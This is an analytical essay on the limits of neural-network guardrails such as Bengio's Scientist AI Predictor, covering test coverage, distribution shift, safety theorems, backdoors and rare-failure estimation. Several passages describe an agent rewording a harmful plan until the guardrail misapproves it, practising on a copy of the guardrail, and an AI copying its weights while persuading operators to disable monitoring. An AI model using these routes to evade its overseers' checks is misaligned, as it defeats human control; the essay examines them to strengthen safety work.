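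Ko and Domke's network gave reliable intervals for datasets slightly larger than any in its training, but not for much larger ones. A rule that refused every larger dataset would reject many good answers. To set a looser rule, someone would first have to measure the size at which the answers become unreliable.

Comparing several networks avoids the need to define distance. Developers can train ten networks from different random starting points and have the system abstain when their answers differ widely. The training queries do not determine the answers to other queries, so disagreement suggests that the data do not settle the question. Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right, because networks of the same design tend to fill gaps in the data in the same way. If no training example combined a blocked drain with heavy rain, all ten might fail to account for the interaction and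 give the same wrong answer.

Bengio and colleagues allow the deployed system to return "no prediction" and fall back on a safe alternative. In their formal design, it abstains when the Predictor estimates that releasing the answer would raise the risk of harm too much. If the Predictor underestimates the harm of an action, it may also underestimate the harm of releasing its answer about that action. They also recommend abstaining when the approximation error is large, but leave measuring that error to later work.

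Their framework suggests one way to check the Predictor's estimate of harm. "The posterior probability of harm is below 5%" is a definite mathematical claim, even when the harm is uncertain, so the Predictor can estimate how probable the claim is. If it returns 0.02 for harm but gives this claim a probability of only 0.6, the 0.02 is unreliable and the system should abstain. The check is useful because it separates uncertainty about the harm from possible error in the calculation. But it relies on another answer from the same network, to a question that its training probably covers even less well than the original.

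Abstaining also has a drawback. Serious errors are rare, so most of the answers a detector flags may be good. The guardrail described earlier badly underestimates the harm of ten proposals in a million. A detector that flags 95% of bad answers and only 5% of good ones would catch nine or ten of them, along with about 50,000 harmless proposals. If people have to review all of these, many will probably approve them without much thought. If the system blocks them all, users may look for one that blocks less.

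### Proofs and probabilities

Checking seems worthwhile partly because people expect checking an answer to be easier than finding one. This is true for a Sudoku puzzle or a mathematical proof. A formal proof may take years to find, but a short program can check it line by line, whether it came from a mathematician or an unreliable network. The proof is a *certificate*, which lets anyone confirm the answer without repeating the search.

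Worden argues that any safety case for a neural network must rest on an outer system that can veto the network's output, because nobody has a usable theory of the network itself. With such a system in place, it doesn't matter what the network does. A proof checker is one example, and the question is whether a similar system can exist for probabilities.

A probability usually comes without a proof that it is correct. If a network returns 0.32 for rain given wet grass, confirming that number exactly means summing over all values of the variables the query left out. For large models, that can be as hard as finding the answer in the first place.

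Some claims about probabilities are easier to certify than others. In the example of the 100 coins that have to satisfy 400 conditions, a single arrangement that works proves that the probability of satisfying them all is above zero, and a program can check that arrangement in an instant. Proving that the probability is zero means ruling out all 1.3 × 10^30 arrangements. There is sometimes a shortcut, but no known method always provides a short proof.

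A lower bound on the chance of harm is also easier to check than an upper bound. If a network claims that an action has at least a 10% chance of causing harm, it can support the claim by describing a few ways the harm could happen that don't overlap, and a world model can confirm that their probabilities add up to at least 10%. A claim that the chance is below 1% has to account for everything that could go wrong, including possibilities nobody has listed. A guardrail can therefore often support a warning with evidence that others can check, but it usually can't do this when it judges an action safe, and mistakenly judging an action safe is the error that can lead to harm.

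Simulation can provide a partial check on the network's answer when the question is about the effects of an action and the starting conditions are known. The world model then only has to run forwards, with no rare evidence to match. If the network puts the probability of harm at 0.02 and the world model's true answer is 0.32, 100 simulated runs should produce about 32 harmful outcomes, and the chance of seeing five or fewer is less than one in a billion. A small number of runs can therefore detect a large error, even when the question is new.

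The smaller a risk is, the more simulation runs it takes to confirm it. When n runs produce no harm, the usual 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/n. Showing that an action has less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster therefore takes about three million runs without one. If the starting conditions are uncertain, the simulation must also draw them from the posterior, which brings back the original problem of inference. The results also depend on the world model, as the weights in importance sampling do, and that model may be wrong.

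## What guarantee coverage can give in deployment

Random testing provides the simplest guarantee that a sample of queries can support. Suppose developers draw a million queries at random from the questions that a guardrail will face, and the guardrail gets every one right. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of a million successes in a row would be

(1 − p)^1,000,000 ≈ e^(−1,000,000p)

This falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3 in a million, so the developers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than that. (This is the same 3/n limit that applied to simulation runs.)

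As in the sample bound for the river, the size of the query space doesn't matter, and here it also doesn't matter whether the network learned a rule or memorized its answers. So we can still measure how often a network fails on random questions, despite the coverage argument.

At a failure rate of 3 in a million, a guardrail that answers a billion queries would fail about 3,000 times. The true rate could be lower, or even zero, because passing every test only rules out higher rates. Lowering the upper limit to one expected failure per billion queries takes about three billion tests without a failure, or about three times as many tests as there are queries in the deployment.

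The test queries also have to be fresh. If developers fix whatever failed and then rerun the same million queries, a second run without failures is weak evidence of reliability. Testing many networks and keeping one that passes weakens the guarantee less. With 1,000 candidates, the 95% limit on the failure rate rises from 3 to about 9.9 in a million.

Somebody must also know the right answers, which is a harder requirement. Nobody can compute the posterior for most queries, so developers would usually have to compare the network's answers with what happened later. Suppose the network gives 10,000 proposals a 2% chance of harm each, and 200 turn out to be harmful. That total matches the network's estimates, but it is also the expected total if 9,375 of the proposals were completely safe and the other 625 each had a 32% chance of harm. To discover the underestimates, developers would need some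 way to tell the 625 apart from the rest.

### When the questions change

The limit of 3 in a million applies only if users ask the same mix of questions as the testers. If the mix differs, but no query is more than k times as likely in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most k times the failure rate in testing.

This ratio can be enormous even when the two mixes look similar. Suppose a query can mention any of 100 facts. The tests include each fact with a probability of 0.5, while real queries include each with a probability of 0.6. For the query that mentions all 100 facts, the ratio is

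(0.6 / 0.5)^100 = 1.2^100 ≈ 8 × 10^7

Multiplying 3 in a million by this ratio gives about 250. A failure rate can't exceed 1, so the bound says nothing.

The problem also arises with less extreme queries. Suppose the network fails exactly when a query mentions 73 or more of the facts. About 2.3 in a million test queries do, so there is roughly a 10% chance that a million tests include none. In use, 0.46% of queries mention that many, which is nearly 2,000 times the rate in testing. A billion queries would then produce about 4.6 million failures, although the average query mentions only 60 facts, compared with 50 in testing.

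Developers who know how the mix of queries will change can test on the new mix. They often can't know this before deployment, and for a guardrail the mix depends on what other systems propose. If some real queries have no chance of appearing in the tests, the largest ratio is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

### Searching for an approval

A user or program that searches over queries changes the mix in the worst possible way, by selecting for errors. Suppose a guardrail wrongly approves one harmful proposal in 100,000, and an agent keeps rewording a harmful plan until a version passes. If each version is like an independent random draw, the agent has a 63% chance of succeeding within 100,000 attempts and a 95% chance within 300,000. The version it carries out is always one the guardrail wrongly approved, even if the guardrail stopped 99.999% of the versions.

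The bound from the previous example gives no useful guarantee against a search that ends only when it finds a failure. All of that search's probability is on failures, so the ratio between the two distributions is at least one divided by the failure rate. Multiplying this ratio by the failure rate gives a bound of at least 1, however low the failure rate was.

A search can select for estimation errors even when nobody intends harm. Suppose a planning program compares a million plans and chooses the one with the lowest estimated chance of harm. Every plan has a true chance of 10%, and the estimates are correct on average, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of two percentage points. The lowest of a million such estimates is typically about 4.86 standard deviations below the average, or roughly 0.3%. Choosing the lowest estimate therefore typically leads the program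 to a plan whose risk it underestimates more than thirtyfold.

Limiting an agent's attempts lowers its chance of getting past a guardrail. An agent that gets only 100 random tries at a guardrail with a miss rate of one in 100,000 has at most a 0.1% chance of success. An agent that learns from each refusal, or practises on its own copy of the guardrail, would do better, which is a reason not to rely on the Predictor alone. *AI Safety* (2026) describes Scientist AI as one component of a wider system that also includes independent verification and operational controls. One such control would be an alarm that sounds when an agent keeps rewording a rejected plan.

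### What Scientist AI assumes about deployment

*Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (Bengio, 2026) lists confidently wrong predictions about harm among the things humanity can't risk from a superintelligent AI. It defines a property called *epistemic caution* that is meant to make such predictions rare.

For a level ρ between 0 and 1, a Predictor fails on a query if its answer is within ρ/2 of 0 or 1 while the posterior is more than ρ away from the same end. With ρ = 0.1, for example, it fails if it assigns a harm a probability below 0.05 when the posterior is above 0.10. The Predictor is epistemically cautious if, for every ρ, its probability of failing on a deployment query falls to zero as training continues.

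The proof that Scientist AI has this property (Proposition 4.14) is short. With ρ = 0.1, every failure involves an error of more than 0.05. Bengio and colleagues assume that an error limit shrinks to zero during training, and that the probability of a deployment query's error exceeding this limit also falls to zero (Assumption 4.13). Once the limit is below 0.05, every failure involves an error above it, so the probability of failure falls to zero too.

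The paper assumes that accuracy on the training queries will carry over to the queries that arrive in use, which the coverage argument disputes. The assumption has some support, because driving the loss J to zero would make every answer match the posterior, whatever the mix of deployment queries. But a network of fixed size may never reach zero loss, and the assumption does not specify how fast the errors shrink.

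Bengio and colleagues compare the rare overconfident answers that may remain after finite training (Remark 4.15) to the failure of a well-established scientific theory when experiments reach conditions nobody had tested.

Here "rare" means that such queries seldom arise in deployment. The paper uses one deployment distribution for every stage of training, but an agent searching for wrong approvals would ask each version of the Predictor different questions, because it would move on to the remaining errors as training removed others. Errors could therefore become rarer in the query space without becoming much rarer in deployment.

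The paper recommends leaving a margin for error. If the Predictor's answers are nearly always within two percentage points of the posterior, and the highest acceptable risk is 5%, the system can approve only actions with an estimated risk below 3%. This protects against ordinary inaccuracy, but not against an answer of 2% where the posterior is 32%, which is the kind of error a search would find.

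Catastrophic harms raise a further problem, because their probabilities are so small that the Predictor's errors have to be much smaller than the convergence assumption might suggest. The paper's guardrail blocks an answer if releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of harm by too much. Suppose releasing an answer raises the chance of a disaster from 0.1% to 1%. The log-odds (using natural logarithms) rise by 2.3, but the probability rises by only 0.009, so a Predictor could miss this tenfold increase completely even if all its answers were within 0.01 of the posterior.

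### A minimum weight for safety questions

The minimum training weight for safety-relevant queries (Requirement 5.17) greatly tightens the bound on their average error. Suppose these queries get 10% of the training weight and J, the average squared error over all training queries, is 10^−6. Even if all of the error falls on the safety queries, their average squared error is at most 10^−5, so at most about one in 9,000 of them, counted by training weight, can be off by 0.3 or more. If they had only a millionth of the weight, they could all be completely wrong at the same J.

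But across the 10^20 equally weighted safety queries considered earlier, an error rate of one in 9,000 still allows about 10^16 errors, and an agent searching for an error needs to find only one. Giving these queries more weight can't offset the exponential growth in their number. Raising their share from 10% to 100% tightens the limit on average error by a factor of ten, while each extra yes-or-no fact that a query can mention triples the number of queries.

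It is also hard to say which queries belong in the group. The requirement covers every query whose released answer could change the probability of the harm. For a broad harm, such as the system escaping human oversight, almost any answer might change the probability slightly. The group would then contain nearly the whole query family, and giving it a minimum weight would achieve nothing. A narrower definition of harm makes the requirement more useful, but designers must then recognize the relevant queries in advance, including those about dangers nobody has seen before.

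Many of these queries are about what would happen if the system released a particular answer. The system will never release most of these answers, so there will be no record of their effects. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls evaluating such counterfactual questions accurately an open problem. The minimum weight ensures that training includes these questions, but the right answers to them still have to come from the world model.

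### Many errors or one misconception

The size of the query space limits coverage, but Bengio and colleagues also use it as a reason to expect that few Predictors will have errors that fit together into a harmful plan. In an informal version of this argument, Fornasiere and colleagues say that pursuing a goal in a complex world takes many coordinated choices, which a network with random initial weights is unlikely to make by chance.

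The formal version is Theorem 5.26. It counts a Predictor as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with never releasing an answer. The posterior supplies the probabilities for this comparison. The bound, outlined earlier, multiplies two numbers that refer to bands of Predictors with similar values of J:

- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training.
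- C_bad is a factor that limits how much training can raise that fraction within any band.

In every band, the fraction of dangerous Predictors after training is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell. Averaging over the bands gives the same limit for training as a whole:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

This result holds at every step of training and doesn't require training to cover the queries or to converge. However, the proof is simple algebra, and the strength of the guarantee depends on how large the two numbers are. If training raised the dangerous fraction in a band from 10^−20 to 10^−3, C_bad would have to be at least 10^17. The theorem would still be true, but it would not show that the Predictor was safe.

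Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither number can be computed directly in practice. Sampling untrained networks would not help much, because nearly all of them have a high J, whereas the networks people would deploy have a low one. Bengio and colleagues suggest that methods from statistical physics might help explore the low-loss bands.

The product can also be far too high. Suppose 1% of the Predictors in one band are dangerous, and training doesn't change that fraction. In another band, training raises the fraction from 10^−20 to 10^−3, a factor of 10^17. The actual fraction never exceeds 1% in either band, but the product of the largest fraction and the largest factor is 10^15. An appendix to the paper avoids this problem by treating each band separately. It also gives a geometric argument for why dangerous Predictors should be rare.

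The argument treats a Predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with roughly one direction for each query. In the simplest case, all arrows in a band have the same length and are equally likely to point in any direction. Suppose there are a million directions, and the harm depends on errors in 10,000 of them. On average, those directions contain 1% of the total squared error. If danger requires them to contain at least 2%, the probability is at most about 10^−677. (The appendix has two quantities in its formula the wrong way round, which would give an even smaller figure of 10^−850.)

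This extreme rarity depends on the number of independent directions. With 200 directions, two of which matter for the harm, the share still averages 1%, but the chance that it reaches 2% is about 14%.

Real networks may have far fewer independent directions than queries. A network with a billion weights can't make independent errors on 10^49 queries, since the same weights produce all the answers. In the extreme case of the river, a network that computed its answers from the river's 199 numbers could get only those numbers wrong, and an error in one of them could change a huge number of answers in a consistent way.

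The argument for accuracy therefore conflicts with the argument for rarity. A network can answer questions absent from its training data only if a few learned quantities determine many answers. But the fewer these quantities are, the fewer independent ways the network can be wrong, and the more likely its errors are to be consistent with one another.

Bengio and colleagues could reply that shared errors are dangerous only if they happen to support a particular harmful plan. This is a good reply for elaborate plans, such as copying the system's weights to another server while persuading its operators to turn off their monitoring. It is weaker when the harm comes from repeating one mistake, as in the mental-health chatbot example.

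An untrained Predictor could cause the guardrail to approve every message. The paper suggests that starting the network with log-odds near zero may help, because its first estimates of harm would then be near one half rather than dangerously low. But the paper's guardrail acts on the difference between two estimates, one for if the chatbot sends the message and one for if it doesn't. If both are one half, the difference is zero, and a guardrail with a positive threshold would approve everything. If the chatbot's messages were harmful, nearly all untrained Predictors would then be dangerous, R_shell would be close to 1, and the theorem would guarantee nothing. The version that treats bands separately could still be useful once training had moved the Predictor out of the high-loss bands.

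Because training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers, C_bad can be large only if danger happens to correlate with information available to the training process, such as the loss gradients. Bengio and colleagues propose testing for this by comparing Predictors with similar losses and checking whether that information predicts which ones score high on a measurable proxy for danger. A strong correlation would count against the assumption.

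Even with a perfect Predictor, the guarantee requires one more assumption, because many individually acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one. Suppose the guardrail blocks any answer that raises the log-odds of harm by 0.01 or more, and the system releases 1,000 answers that each raise them by 0.009. If the increases add up, the total is 9, which turns a one-in-10,000 chance of harm into a chance of about 45%. Bengio and colleagues therefore say that designers must check or assume that the guardrail keeps the total risk acceptable when the Predictor matches the posterior exactly. They suggest dividing a fixed risk budget among the answers, but leave the details to later work.

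Under that condition, the paper also gives a simpler safety result that does not require C_bad to be small. As the Predictor approaches the posterior, the guarded system approaches the safety of one that uses the posterior. The result still depends on the Predictor becoming accurate on the queries of interest, which again raises the question of whether training covers them.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), an announcement from the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, describes the paper's argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and not as an absolute guarantee. The argument concerns hidden goals in the Predictor itself. It does not cover isolated honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or the safety of larger agentic systems built on the Predictor. The paper also excludes adversarial queries, though the design is expected to provide some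 protection against them.

These exclusions matter for a guardrail because an untrusted agent searching for an approval produces adversarial queries, and one honest mistake by the Predictor is enough for it to succeed. A Predictor with no hidden goals could therefore still be an unreliable guardrail. The theorem addresses the real danger of hidden goals, but the coverage argument is mostly about honest mistakes.

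Published criticism seems to focus on the earlier Scientist AI proposal rather than this theorem. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mainly objects that a truthful answer to "How can cancer be cured?" might include building a dangerous agent, and that a system can't work out the correct causal model without making causal assumptions or taking actions. A commenter replied that some useful causal assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally come before their effects.

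The second objection is relevant to coverage because even perfect accuracy on observational queries does not generally determine the answers to interventional ones. But Scientist AI doesn't have to perform every experiment itself, because its data can include the results of experiments that people have already run. The objection is strongest for kinds of action that nobody has tried, which are also the ones a guardrail most needs to evaluate.

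### Guarantees that do not rely on random tests

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant faults in a network that no efficient test of its inputs and outputs will find. Other methods therefore examine the network's weights and internal activity.

One approach is to prove that a network performs well on all inputs without running it on each one. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using small networks that find the largest number in a list. There are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible lists of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Running the network on all of them would prove its exact accuracy, but the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the length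 of the list.

A shorter proof uses an explanation of how the network works. Suppose the network finds the largest number in a list by giving it the most attention. In a simplified version of the proof, a program measures how strongly the network favours the larger number in each of the 4,096 possible pairs, then assumes the worst case for the rest of the list. If the network would still choose the larger number, it must be right on every list that contains those numbers in those roles, including untested lists.

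Gross and colleagues wrote 102 such proof strategies and tested them on 151 networks. Shorter proofs tended to require a better understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds on its accuracy. The main obstacle was that a proof has to assume the worst about each small part of the network's behaviour that the explanation leaves out. These worst cases add up until the bound is too loose to be useful, a problem that would probably be much more serious in a large network. In later work, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) obtained a useful bound for a harder type of layer, but again in small networks that did simple arithmetic.

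Such a proof is the most direct answer to the coverage argument, because it replaces checking an exponentially long list of queries with checking a short list of facts about the network. It still needs a definition of a correct answer that a program can check. This is easy to provide for finding the largest number in a list, and feasible for the river, where a short program computes the posterior. There is usually no such program for deciding whether an agent's plan will cause harm, but developers might still prove weaker properties, such as that adding a known danger to a plan never lowers the estimated risk.

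If a proof is not feasible, it may be possible to estimate how often a network makes an error too rare to appear in random tests. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared two ways of estimating such probabilities in small language models. The chosen outputs had probabilities between about one in a billion and one in 100,000, and both methods used far fewer runs than random sampling would need.

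The first method uses importance sampling, which can also check a posterior. It searches for inputs that produce the rare output, then corrects its estimate for having looked for them. The second method records the network's internal activity on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to it, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the rare output, so it doesn't need to find an example. Both methods did better than random sampling, and the first did better than the second.

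A search can overlook a hard-to-find kind of failure, and then its estimate will be far too low. Extrapolation could in principle detect a danger without an example of it, but its estimate is only as accurate as the assumed shape of the distribution. Neither method gives the guaranteed upper limit that a million clean tests would. Both also need a precise description of the input distribution, so a change in the mix of questions can still undermine the result.

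*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) addresses the gap between small tests and large deployments more directly. A language model that chooses its words partly at random has some chance of giving a harmful response to any query, even if it usually gives a safe one. The researchers measured this chance for each test query and found that the highest chances grew predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast risks for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

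That is the same as the gap between a million tests and a billion deployed queries. For a Predictor, which returns a single number, developers could similarly try to extrapolate the size of its largest errors, at least on queries with known answers. But the forecast assumes later queries come from the same source as the tests and that the trend continues. The first assumption fails if an agent searches for the guardrail's mistakes, and the second fails if there is a failure unlike any in the tests.
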